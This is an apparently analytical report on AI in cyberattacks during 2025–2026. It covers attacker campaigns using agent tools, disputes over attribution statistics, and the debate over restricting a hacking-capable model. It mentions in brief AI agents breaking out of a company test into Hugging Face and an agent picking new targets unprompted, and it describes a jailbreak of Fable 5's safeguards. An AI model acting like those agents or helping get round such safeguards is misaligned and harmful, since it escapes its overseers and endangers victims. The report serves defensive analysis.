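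AI is clearly doing substantial work in real attacks, but how much of an attack it can do alone varies widely. This matters mainly because it affects how many attacks one person can run. If an intrusion takes a skilled criminal 40 hours, and agents reduce the criminal's own work to four, the same person can attempt ten times as many intrusions, even though the agents aren't fully autonomous.

### Which models they used

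None of these reports identifies Mythos Preview as the attacker's tool. The FBI found Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash models, in most of the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it analysed. The Flash models were cheap and capable enough, and they had no observable safeguards against requests attackers presented as penetration testing.

| Campaign | Model or tool | Attempted | Best evidence of success |
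|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, September 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | About 30 organisations | Anthropic's account, which outsiders could not fully check |
| Online shops, from September 2026 | Apparently DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, through Claude Code | More than 1,200 websites | More than 100 in the attacker's system; a few acknowledged by victims |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | ARTEX, model not named | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
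| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model | More than 200 organisations | Nine confirmed, about 140 judged compromised |

An attack that uses Claude Code does not necessarily use a Claude model, because people can connect the program to models from other companies. The label on the attacker's software in the Cairn campaign combined "claudecode" with the name of the DeepSeek model. Fagerland inferred from this that Anthropic's program was sending its requests to the cheaper Chinese model. If he is right, no Claude model received the requests, so Claude's safeguards played no part in that campaign.

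The autumn's attacks therefore do little to show whether Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview. They are much better evidence for Richard Horne's worry about ordinary attacks becoming easier. Breaching a neglected website with a $4 search doesn't require the skill that Mythos Preview showed in the Firefox experiment.

They also show how quickly attackers could start using a better model once it is available. Someone who already runs ARTEX only has to connect the new model, without learning a new method. The unskilled attackers of October had systems that would get better at hacking without any effort on their part.

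### How CrowdStrike counts

CrowdStrike has published the most-quoted figures on the growth of attacks by AI agents. The company observed about 45 in September and 126 in October up to about the 29th, or 2.8 times as many. These figures cover only two months, so they don't measure growth since April, when the argument over Mythos Preview began.

The figure does not count victims either, since Vapor Panda alone compromised roughly 140 organisations, more than the October total. It may count whole campaigns, or only attacks that CrowdStrike saw on its own customers' machines. Better detection could also explain part of the rise. Analysts who have learned to recognise ARTEX, which leaves its own name in files and accounts, will notice its use in attacks that they might have attributed to a human hacker in September.

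Detection probably doesn't explain all of the increase, though. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers had already said in an interview for *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) that he had tracked 26 attackers who used agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that. Agents also work too fast to be easily mistaken for people. Meyers said a hacker at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

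In December, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said on television that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted (reported in Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). "AI-assisted" could include a human hacker who asks a chatbot to write one script, so this figure can't be compared with the count of attacks by agents. It also doesn't show whether the total number of attacks has changed, because hackers could adopt AI without carrying out more attacks.

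CrowdStrike's data suggest that intrusions had barely increased before the autumn. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) reports that the company saw a rise of about 4% in a year, less than in the previous reporting period. One of the fastest-growing methods was to phone people while pretending to be the IT department, which requires no software flaw. Such incidents doubled in the first half of 2026.

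Kurtz's company, CrowdStrike, profits from the threat he describes. When he spoke, its quarterly revenue had grown by 28% and its shares had risen by 22% in a week. This is a reason to trust the company's counts more than his descriptions, but not to ignore the counts. CrowdStrike also produced the estimate of 4% growth, which did nothing to frighten customers.

### Proofpoint's clumsy criminals

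On 11 November, two days before the FBI's notice, Selena Larson of the security firm Proofpoint told a conference in Dublin that AI had not significantly changed the threat and had often made attacks less effective. She called the idea that it automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". According to Infosecurity Magazine, she based this on Proofpoint's analysis of recent campaigns in which criminals had used AI.

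Some of the malicious software that Proofpoint examined did not run, or had comments that misdescribed the code. The criminal group TA4903 had long impersonated US government bodies in carefully made emails. After it adopted AI, the subject lines stopped matching the attachments, and some messages were blank. Larson also described a set of browser exploits that attackers had used AI to write from patch notes. These often malfunctioned, and were so noisy that defenders could easily spot them.

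The TA4903 example is good evidence because it compares a group with its own earlier work. Most of the other evidence has a selection problem. Proofpoint may recognise AI mostly when it fails, because an email with a blank body and a mismatched subject looks automated, while a convincing AI-written email looks like a person wrote it. CrowdStrike's method has the opposite bias, since it is more likely to detect an agent that has got far enough to issue hundreds of commands.

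The two companies probably see mostly different attackers. Proofpoint is best known for filtering email, so it sees large numbers of criminals trying to deceive people at the start of an attack. CrowdStrike's software runs on companies' machines and records what intruders do after they get in. A group like Vapor Panda appears mainly in CrowdStrike's data, and one like TA4903 mainly in Proofpoint's. Vapor Panda's operator also told the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's monitoring software, where the company couldn't observe them.

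The two accounts agree more than their headlines do where their evidence overlaps. Google's researchers found that ARTEX relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and generated hundreds of log entries through trial and error. Larson thought that AI was speeding up attacks on weaknesses professionals had understood for years, and concluded that defence should remain the same. The FBI also called ARTEX noisy, but warned that its speed left defenders little time to coordinate a response.

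Larson can be right about the quality of attacks and CrowdStrike about their number. Suppose a skilled crew attacks ten companies a month and gets into five. It then switches to AI agents, which are clumsy and succeed only 8% of the time but can attack 500 companies a month, so it gets into 40. A researcher who examined a sample of the crew's attacks would report that AI had made them worse, even though the crew now had 35 more victims a month.

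### More attacks, more break-ins, more damage

There is strong evidence that attackers are making more attempts with AI. It comes from several companies, the FBI and the attackers' own exposed systems, and the same tools appear across these sources. The evidence about total attempts, with and without AI, is weaker because nobody can count unnoticed attacks.

Successful attacks also seem to have increased, but AI's share of the increase is uncertain. On 27 October Norway's National Security Authority reported that successful cyber operations against Norwegian organisations had tripled over the previous six months, many of them with serious consequences. Yet it had recorded no offensive use of AI in Norway, according to Європейська правда's *Норвегія заявила про високий рівень кіберризиків для національної безпеки* (2026). Norwegian investigators may have missed some AI agents. But if they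 are roughly right, successful attacks can triple for reasons largely unrelated to AI, and a rise elsewhere in the same months may share some of those causes.

The British figures are inconclusive. ITPro reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. That year ended before the busiest period for ARTEX. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in attacks from September onwards, through weaknesses that were not new. The rise fits the American accounts of ARTEX, but an increase in ordinary attacks on the same weaknesses could also explain it.

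Damage is the hardest to measure. Besides the South Korean cases, Gambit documented a series of break-ins in September, in which agents helped someone break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 payment card records. These are real losses of privacy, but the harm varies with the type of record. A bank can cancel a stolen card before anyone uses it, but a patient in Argentina has no way to make a leaked medical history private again. None of these reports includes a total for the money victims lost, or an estimate of what they would have lost to the same criminals working without AI.

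Incident counts can also mislead. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but it includes AI systems that escaped their developers' control as well as those that attackers used deliberately. Accidents like the Hugging Face intrusion are important evidence of what agents can do, but poor evidence of what criminals are doing.

Google's researchers expect the tools to become stealthier and to need less supervision. According to Enikos.gr, the researchers find them relatively easy to detect for now. Detection helps an organisation only if someone is available to respond, and by December responders were in short supply. Kurtz said that demand for help after an intrusion was at a high point across the industry, and that companies without a contract already in place had to wait in line. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* repeats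 a Reuters story, which it acknowledges might be apocryphal, about a ransomware gang that told a company trying to pay to "wait patiently" until it had capacity. The queue for responders could increase the damage, since an intruder left undisturbed for an extra week can do more harm with the same tools.

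## How incidents come to be blamed on AI

People who respond to a break-in need to know how the intruders got in, what they took and whether they are still there. They can usually repair the damage without knowing whether an AI model helped, so many have little reason to find out. Reporters, ministers and campaigners want to know whether AI was involved, often within days, and they can usually find someone willing to give them an answer.

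### What investigators can see

Investigators can see which commands the intruders ran and when, and which files they left behind. They rarely see what the intruders typed into a chatbot, so they have to infer AI use from indirect signs.

The most common sign that an attack used AI is speed, but an ordinary program can also issue a thousand commands an hour. Vectra AI, a security company, describes self-copying programs that have spread through a library of shared code since 2025 by following fixed instructions. The programs left Claude's name in their records and searched for passwords to AI services, although no model was making the decisions. Adapting during the attack is a better sign. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes a session in which a model's attack failed, and the model rated the target as low-value and looked for a better one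 without a person telling it to.

Another sign is the style of the code. In 2025 the researcher Paul McCarty concluded that AI had written a program for stealing cryptocurrency, mainly because it contained emojis and unusually detailed comments, according to Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers*. That is a reasonable guess, but some people also write detailed comments, and a careful criminal can delete the ones AI writes.

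Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* describes two cases in which the evidence of AI use differed greatly. In the first, a ransomware attack, the code included explanations of each step, and the intruder tested the victim's files more methodically than people usually do. The ransomware then encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. Sophos thought AI might have written some of the tools but called the evidence circumstantial. In the second case, its investigators found the attacker's source code online, with a record of each change, so they didn't have to guess from the style. An account named "claude" had made some of the changes, alongside a person's account, and the files included a plan for the malware.

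Sophos reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI, and confirmed only 34 as hostile activity. In 25 of the others, a developer's harmless AI tool had set off an alarm, and the remaining 27 merely contained an AI-related word. Sophos then added four cases from other investigations to the 34. In 35 of these 38 cases, the attackers were exploiting AI products or their names, mostly by offering fake copies of programs like Claude. Attackers had used AI as a tool in only three, and Sophos confirmed no case in which an AI agent ran the attack.

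### Who gains from the label

Blaming an incident on AI can help a security company sell protection against AI attacks, and a victim may find it less embarrassing to blame a powerful new technology than an old password. It also gives ministers and campaigners who want stricter rules for AI an example to cite. AI developers, opponents of regulation, and officials who want to calm the public benefit when nobody mentions AI. A company whose own AI tool let the intruders in may also prefer not to mention it.

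Once somebody has blamed an incident on AI, the label can spread without anyone checking it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026), is about a CrowdStrike report that covers many attacks. An earlier entry, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025), gives reasons, marked as AI-generated, for calling its subject an "AI Incident". A count that treats each such entry as a separate attack will include publications as well as attacks.

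### The 80% figure

In April 2025 a research programme at MIT's business school published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper whose subtitle referred to a world in which 80% of ransomware attacks are "AI-Driven". Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells security products. By September the trade press was repeating the number as fact. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had powered 80.83% of 2,800 attacks and that the statistic came from comprehensive real-world data.

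Security researchers began to criticize the paper in late October. Gooding (2025) reported that it cited as evidence US government advisories that did not mention AI. According to Techzine, critics could not tell how the authors had decided that an attack involved AI, and noticed that some of the malware in the paper had been inactive for years. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, had laughed at the paper, and laughed harder when he read its methods. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

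A small choice about what to count can produce a precise but greatly inflated figure for AI attacks. Suppose a gang carries out 200 attacks, and one member uses a chatbot to write the emails for one of them. A researcher who classifies the gang as an AI user and counts all its attacks will report 200 AI attacks instead of one.

Kevin Beaumont, the paper's most prominent critic, replied with evidence from ransomware investigators. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that intruders still got in through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. This makes the 80% figure very hard to believe if "AI-driven" means that AI carried out most of the attack. But a criminal could have used AI to write the message used to steal a password, so Beaumont's evidence doesn't show that the true share was zero, and nobody knew what it was before or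 after the paper was withdrawn.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported in its first sentence that there was no evidence of AI in the attack. A reader who saw only the headline would probably have assumed that AI was involved. Days after the theft, Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder and a shareholder, warned that AI was making hacking easier because it could find flaws in code quickly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*.

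Binance's own account of the theft is mostly about deceived employees. In June, an employee who wanted to try an AI programming tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a fake copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for managing software. Binance replaced the computer, but the intruders had learned who worked on the company's digital wallets. One intruder then posed as a recruiter, interviewed another engineer for a job entirely by text, and gave the engineer a test assignment that contained malicious code. In October, the intruders used that engineer's computer to reach an AI tool inside Binance, then used the tool to take over a colleague's computer.

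AI was therefore involved twice, first as bait and later as one of the victim's own tools. Dir.bg's *Фалшив AI инструмент помогнал за рекордната кражба от Binance*, a Bulgarian report that sets out these steps, merges the two in its headline as "a fake AI tool", although the AI tool was real and the fake program was Homebrew.

Ori Segal, who runs Cybore, thought the hijacked tool was the only new element. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, he argued that none of the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions, required a language model. He is probably right, because North Korean hackers, whom the FBI blamed for the theft, didn't need AI to invent the fake job interview. But the thieves could have used a model to write the recruiter's messages, and Binance would have had no way to tell. Segal showed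 that the thieves didn't need AI of their own, but not that they used none.

The practical lesson is to limit what an internal AI tool is allowed to do. The theft is almost no evidence of whether models like Mythos Preview are good at hacking, even though someone could accurately call it "AI-enabled".

### The outages of November

Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email, American air travel, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency's (NSA) internal classified network suffered failures. Many people suspected a cyberattack, perhaps by AI agents. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes a Republican senator who said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world.

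T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, made the same argument in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). He thought coincidence was statistically improbable and suspected a shared cause, such as a common supplier or AI. Whether he is right about the statistics depends on how often such services fail in a normal week. Suppose there are 200 services whose failure would make national news, and each fails once every two years, independently of the others. About two would fail in an average week, but six or more would fail in about one week in 70, or once every year or two, without any common cause. These numbers are only illustrative, and Marlin may have had better ones, but he didn't give any.

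Hurried patching could also have been a common cause of the failures, with no attacker involved. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, said in the article that companies were installing emergency patches within hours, often without full testing, in software that everything else depends on. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, attributed the failures at banks and the NSA to a rapid series of patches for flaws that AI had found.

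The organisations' own explanations, most of them collected in IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, only partly support this.

| Service | Stated cause | Connection with hurried patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A network change exposed a defect in a fix that Microsoft had been installing since the summer | A fix was involved, but apparently not a rushed one |
| US air traffic | A fault in the aviation agency's network | None reported |
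| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Likely, according to accounts from the banking industry |
| Apple | An internal update | Not stated |
| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | Likely, according to the Cato Institute |

Patching probably explains some of the failures, but many people used it to explain all of them before the evidence supported that. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, denied that there had been a cyberattack and blamed upgrades to old systems. He also told Congress that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

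The aviation agency reported about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, according to InfoCity's *Кибератаки и сбои ноября затронули мировых IT-гигантов* (2026). Faulty machines that keep trying to reconnect can produce the same pattern as an attack. Even experts with full access to a network can mistake a fault for an attack. When Cloudflare failed in November 2025, its engineers at first suspected an attack, because the service kept recovering and failing again and a separate status page happened to go down too. The cause was a database change that had made one file too large, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019*. On the day of the outage, before the cause was known, Exame's *IAs podem derrubar a internet?* (2025) linked the failure to Anthropic's report, published a few days earlier, of an AI-run espionage campaign.

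Real attacks also took place in the week of the 2026 outages. InfoCity describes one that put malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations through a service they all used, and another that led Japan to shut down its supercomputer Fugaku. The FBI published its warning about ARTEX on the Friday that flights stopped, so someone following the news could easily have connected the two.

If the patching explanation is right even for the banks, AI did contribute to the disruption, because it found the flaws that people were hurrying to fix. The new ability can therefore cause real harm without an attacker. Senator Mark Warner meant roughly this when he blamed AI for the pressure to patch everything at once. But most people will read "AI played a role in the outages" as a claim about an attack.

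### The attack on the pensions department

Someone attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions on the evening of 26 November. The department took its online pension and benefit services down as a precaution, some of them for more than 48 hours. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs, "We are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack."

Burnham cited the "speed and nature of the activity" as evidence, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. He said this did "indicate" the use of AI tools, which is a weaker claim than confirming it. The government named no tool, method or culprit, and Burnham had only just asked for an expert review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warned against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

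Burnham may well have been right that AI was involved. The rise in attacks that the NCSC had reported since September involved agentic frameworks, so AI was a plausible cause before anyone examined the department's computers. The NCSC was also helping with the investigation and might have shown him evidence he couldn't publish. But the only reason he gave publicly would apply to many automated attacks.

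At the same hearing, he also used the attack to support his call for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and he read from a letter in which AISI warned about the accelerating pace of AI development. The attack has little to do with human control of AI unless investigators find that no person ordered it. According to the NCSC, the tools used in the autumn's attacks let criminals work faster, more persistently and at a lower cost, but gave them no new abilities.

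### Lawson's analysis

Sean Lawson, who has studied the language of American cyber security debates, thinks commentators often combine unrelated events into one large threat. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) describes several ways they do this. Conflation is treating different dangers as one. Strategic ambiguity is wording a claim so vaguely that the audience supplies the conclusion. Appropriation is using the fear caused by one kind of event to warn about another, and determinism is presenting a possible future as certain.

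His main example is Gary Marcus's 22 October post, with a headline about US banks "taking hits from AI agents". Marcus listed the banks together with attacks in Japan, a Latin American "Cybercartel", deepfakes, and an attack on French supermarket refrigerators that "may have been facilitated by agents". He concluded that his prediction of a "perfect storm" had come true and that regulation should cover more than the most advanced models.

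On 11 October someone raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French shops overnight, spoiling the food. Lawson objected that there was little sign of AI, and that the page Marcus linked to didn't mention AI agents. On 9 November, France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that French officials based this on the attackers' infrastructure, similarities to the unit's earlier attacks, and traces of Farsi. According to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, the attackers had found the refrigerators with a tool that scans the internet for connected devices. None of this later evidence concerns AI, so Lawson was right that Marcus had no good reason to include the case.

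The early guesses in the other direction were not much better. In The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026), the British security expert Ken Munro said the attack could easily be "kids messing around" and doubted that a government would target only some of France's refrigerators. He was right that the attack looked easy, but a state could still carry out an easy attack. The computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran speculated that an AI laboratory's experiment might have gone wrong. Rediff's *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets* was among the articles that repeated this.

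Marcus's claim that banks were "taking hits" also looks misleading, although the banks did have a real problem. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) explains that the agents typically entered accounts after customers had given an AI assistant their login details. Morgan Stanley had recorded no rogue agents, according to a source cited in Gândul's *Marile bănci din SUA blochează accesul agenților AI în conturile clienților*. Still, some agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, and one bank official said it was hard to tell an authorised agent from a rogue one.

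Lawson is less convincing about motives. An honest writer would also use "may have been" for something uncertain, and Lawson can't show that Marcus chose the words to mislead. A more useful test is whether the writer gives any reason for the possibility, and Marcus gave none here. His prediction could still be right even though his examples were poor. Three weeks after Lawson's essay, the FBI confirmed that attackers were using ARTEX, which was much better evidence for Marcus's warning than the refrigerators were.

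### The AI use that nobody counts

In all the cases so far, people blamed AI for incidents in which its role was absent, unproven or unimportant. The opposite mistake, overlooking AI's role in an attack, may be at least as common, but it is harder to illustrate because such attacks aren't reported as AI attacks. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wrote in February that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had resulted from new AI abilities or from conventional methods.

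Much of what AI does for an attacker happens before the attack. A model can choose the targets, translate the emails, or find a software flaw, but the victim sees only the result, which doesn't show whether a person or a model did the work. Investigators who find that intruders used a stolen password will record a stolen password, even if an AI model wrote the message that tricked an employee into revealing it.

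As with the exposed copies of Cairn, researchers often discover the AI only because an attacker was careless. Google found a hacking tool that compared software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the maker had fixed, and then attacked systems without the fix. It found the tool because the attackers had left a server open to the internet, according to Entrevue's *Autonomous AI agents used to hack French sites, Google sounds the alarm*. Without that mistake, the victims might have seen only a familiar kind of attack on an unpatched system. Sophos learned from leaked chats that a ransomware gang called The Gentlemen had promoted to its members a model with its refusals removed, which a victim's computers would not have revealed.

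AI developers can see more than victims can, because attackers who use their services have to send them requests. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a year of the company's investigations into misuse to sort attackers' methods into a standard catalogue. But a developer can't see what people do with a model on their own machines. Il Foglio reports that the North Korean group Kimsuky runs its models locally. Researchers found signs of an AI programming agent only in the hidden data of some documents the group used to conceal malicious software.

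Defenders can also be unsure what happened on their own systems. In two of its cases, Sophos confirmed that malicious code from a poisoned AI software package had run on a computer, but could not confirm whether a person or an AI agent had installed the package.

Sophos found no attack run by an AI agent, but its investigators may have missed some, and its sample ended in June, the month before ARTEX appeared. Sophos pointed out that a few months is a long time in this field.

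Investigators can wrongly blame AI for some attacks and still undercount the attacks that used it. Suppose attackers used AI in 40 of 100 attacks, and investigators recognised it in 10 of those but also wrongly reported it in 6 of the other 60. The public would hear about 16 AI attacks. More than a third of those reports would be false, yet the total would be less than half the true number. A sceptic who checked each report would find many errors and might wrongly conclude that people were exaggerating the use of AI.

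### Questions to ask about a report

A reader who comes across a new "AI-enabled" attack can learn a lot from a few questions:

1. What did the AI do? It may have run the attack, written one script, served as bait, or belonged to the victim.
2. What did investigators actually find? A record of the attacker's instructions to a model is far better evidence than speed or tidy code.
3. Would they have found the same thing if the attacker had used ordinary software?
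4. Has anyone finished the investigation, and can people outside it check the result?
5. Could the attack have worked without AI, and if so, did AI make it cheaper or let the attacker reach more victims?
6. If the report gives a percentage, what is it a percentage of, and how did the authors classify the cases they were unsure about?
7. Who applied the label, and would they have said the same if the evidence had pointed the other way?
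8. If the report says that AI was not involved, did anyone look for it, and would they have been able to see it?

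## Whether restricting access helps defenders

Even if AI models have a real new ability to hack, withholding them may not reduce harm, because most defenders lose access along with the attackers. In April, Anthropic justified restricting access by saying that a few important defenders would get a head start and that their work would protect everyone else.

### The head-start argument

In May, Anthropic wrote that Project Glasswing helped the most important defenders "gain an asymmetric advantage". The reasoning has four steps:

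1. Defenders use the restricted model to find flaws in important software.
2. The software's makers confirm the flaws and write fixes.
3. Users install the fixes.
4. Attackers get an equally good model, but the flaws it finds are already closed.

The plan fully protects a machine only if its owner installs the fix before attackers get their model. Suppose attackers get theirs 150 days after the restricted release, which is within AISI's estimate of four to seven months for open-weight models. Suppose also that a water company uses a program with a serious flaw. The program's maker takes two weeks to write a fix, which is the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. The other times in this table are illustrative.

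| Days needed | Quarterly patching | Quarterly patching, search ten times as fast | Monthly patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Checking and reporting it | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Writing the fix | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Installing the fix | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Total | 194 | 167 | 134 |
| Compared with day 150 | 44 days late | 17 days late | 16 days early |

Monthly patching saves 60 days and fixes the flaw in time, while a model that searches ten times as fast saves only 27 days and still leaves the company exposed. Installing patches is the slowest step here, so speeding it up helps most.

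The restriction still helps when a fix comes late. If attackers had got the model on the first day, they could have used it against the company for up to 194 days instead of 44. But IAPS points out that industrial sites often run old systems whose makers no longer issue patches. For those systems, a restriction only postpones the attack, unless the owner uses the time to replace or disconnect them.

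The head start can also make slow users less safe for a while. With quarterly patching, the maker publishes the fix on day 104, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. An attacker who can do that with an older model doesn't have to wait until day 150. The water company would then be exposed for 90 days to a flaw that might have stayed hidden without Project Glasswing. Installing patches faster would reduce this risk, but hurried patching has its own dangers and may have contributed to some of the November outages.

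### What Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the early figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones. The November totals include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
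|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Each week between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports and patched about 23 flaws. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

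That calculation probably makes the danger look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that aren't real. Maintainers also seem to deal with the worst flaws first. By 22 May, they had patched 14% of the flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical (75 of 530) and 2% of the others (22 of 1,066). Anthropic expected many more patches within its usual 90-day disclosure window, and it may have missed some that maintainers released without an announcement.

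Many flaws hadn't been reported to the maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic lists only 1,862 as reported after such a review. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many of the rest. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

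Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, checked the records about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that other people can find the same flaws, which makes a long queue dangerous. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings.

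Garrity also doubted Anthropic's rate of true positives because the public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. That comparison is weak evidence because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws an entry when somebody edits its details or finds that the flaw was already known. But the same page supports Garrity's broader complaint, because Anthropic's rate counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity also could not reconcile the ledger's 202 fixes with the 421 on the dashboard at the time.

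Bruce Schneier complained earlier that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he said there was "something fishy" about the data. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended, so outsiders can check those, but most of the reported flaws remain hidden.

These totals leave out the partners' own software, where Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws by May but gave no total for fixes. Companies may repair their own code much faster than volunteers can. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic service patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their code using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. Those flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious, but the comparison suggests that how many people could make repairs mattered more than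 exclusive access to the best model.

None of the figures measures how many users installed the fixes. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix. Project Glasswing's record is good evidence that the search worked and that repairs to open-source software fell far behind, but it doesn't show how many machines became safer before attackers had a comparable model.

### Barak's case for releasing it with refusals

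Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic in April to make Mythos Preview generally available. He argued that Anthropic could have the model refuse more hacking requests than necessary at first, or pass risky ones to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with Codex. He thought that keeping a model for internal use only was risky, and that a developer learns much more about a model by releasing it.

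The argument that defenders needed time to secure the most important software first holds only if the refusals would fail. If they worked, the public would get a better programming assistant, attackers would gain little, and the Glasswing partners could use an unfiltered version to look for flaws in the meantime. So Barak and Anthropic disagreed mainly about whether the safeguards were good enough in April.

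Anthropic didn't think so. As late as 22 May, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. By then OpenAI had been doing roughly what Barak recommended for a month, by selling GPT-5.5, a somewhat weaker model. The known attackers that autumn mostly used cheap Chinese models instead. This is mildly reassuring about the policy, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.5's filters worked, because the attackers may have preferred the lower price.

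Anthropic adopted a similar approach on 9 June with Fable 5. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. It deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards.

Amazon researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models could find all the flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. The bypass therefore gave an attacker nothing that older models couldn't provide. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more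 than 99% of the time but also interrupted routine programming more often.

By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, for Fable 5. That supports Barak's view that a company can release such a model with strong refusals. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic could have done so in April, because the safeguards it released in June took extra work and outsiders never saw how the earlier ones performed. Not every company had good safeguards, since testers could often persuade OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to give forbidden hacking help.

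Barak's concern about internal use looked stronger after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a company test. Keeping a model from customers does not prevent that kind of accident, though a public release would not have fixed OpenAI's test environment either. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how developers run and contain their models.

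### Defenders without access

Releasing a model with strong refusals gives the public most of its abilities, but it doesn't help a small company that wants to search its own software for flaws. The filters are likely to block that request because an attacker could ask for the same thing. The company needs an unfiltered model, and in April Anthropic gave one only to organisations it had picked.

IAPS noted that the known participants did not include major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. It also worried that many open-source projects couldn't afford to run a model that cost about five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6. An independent researcher who pays to search for flaws may earn little or nothing by reporting one, but could sell it to criminals or a government.

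Anthropic's best answer is that one repair can protect people who never had access to the model. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a guesthouse owner who uses Windows gets the fix too. This is a good reason to give access first to the makers of widely used software. But those companies can't fix a customer's own settings or a program that only one hospital uses.

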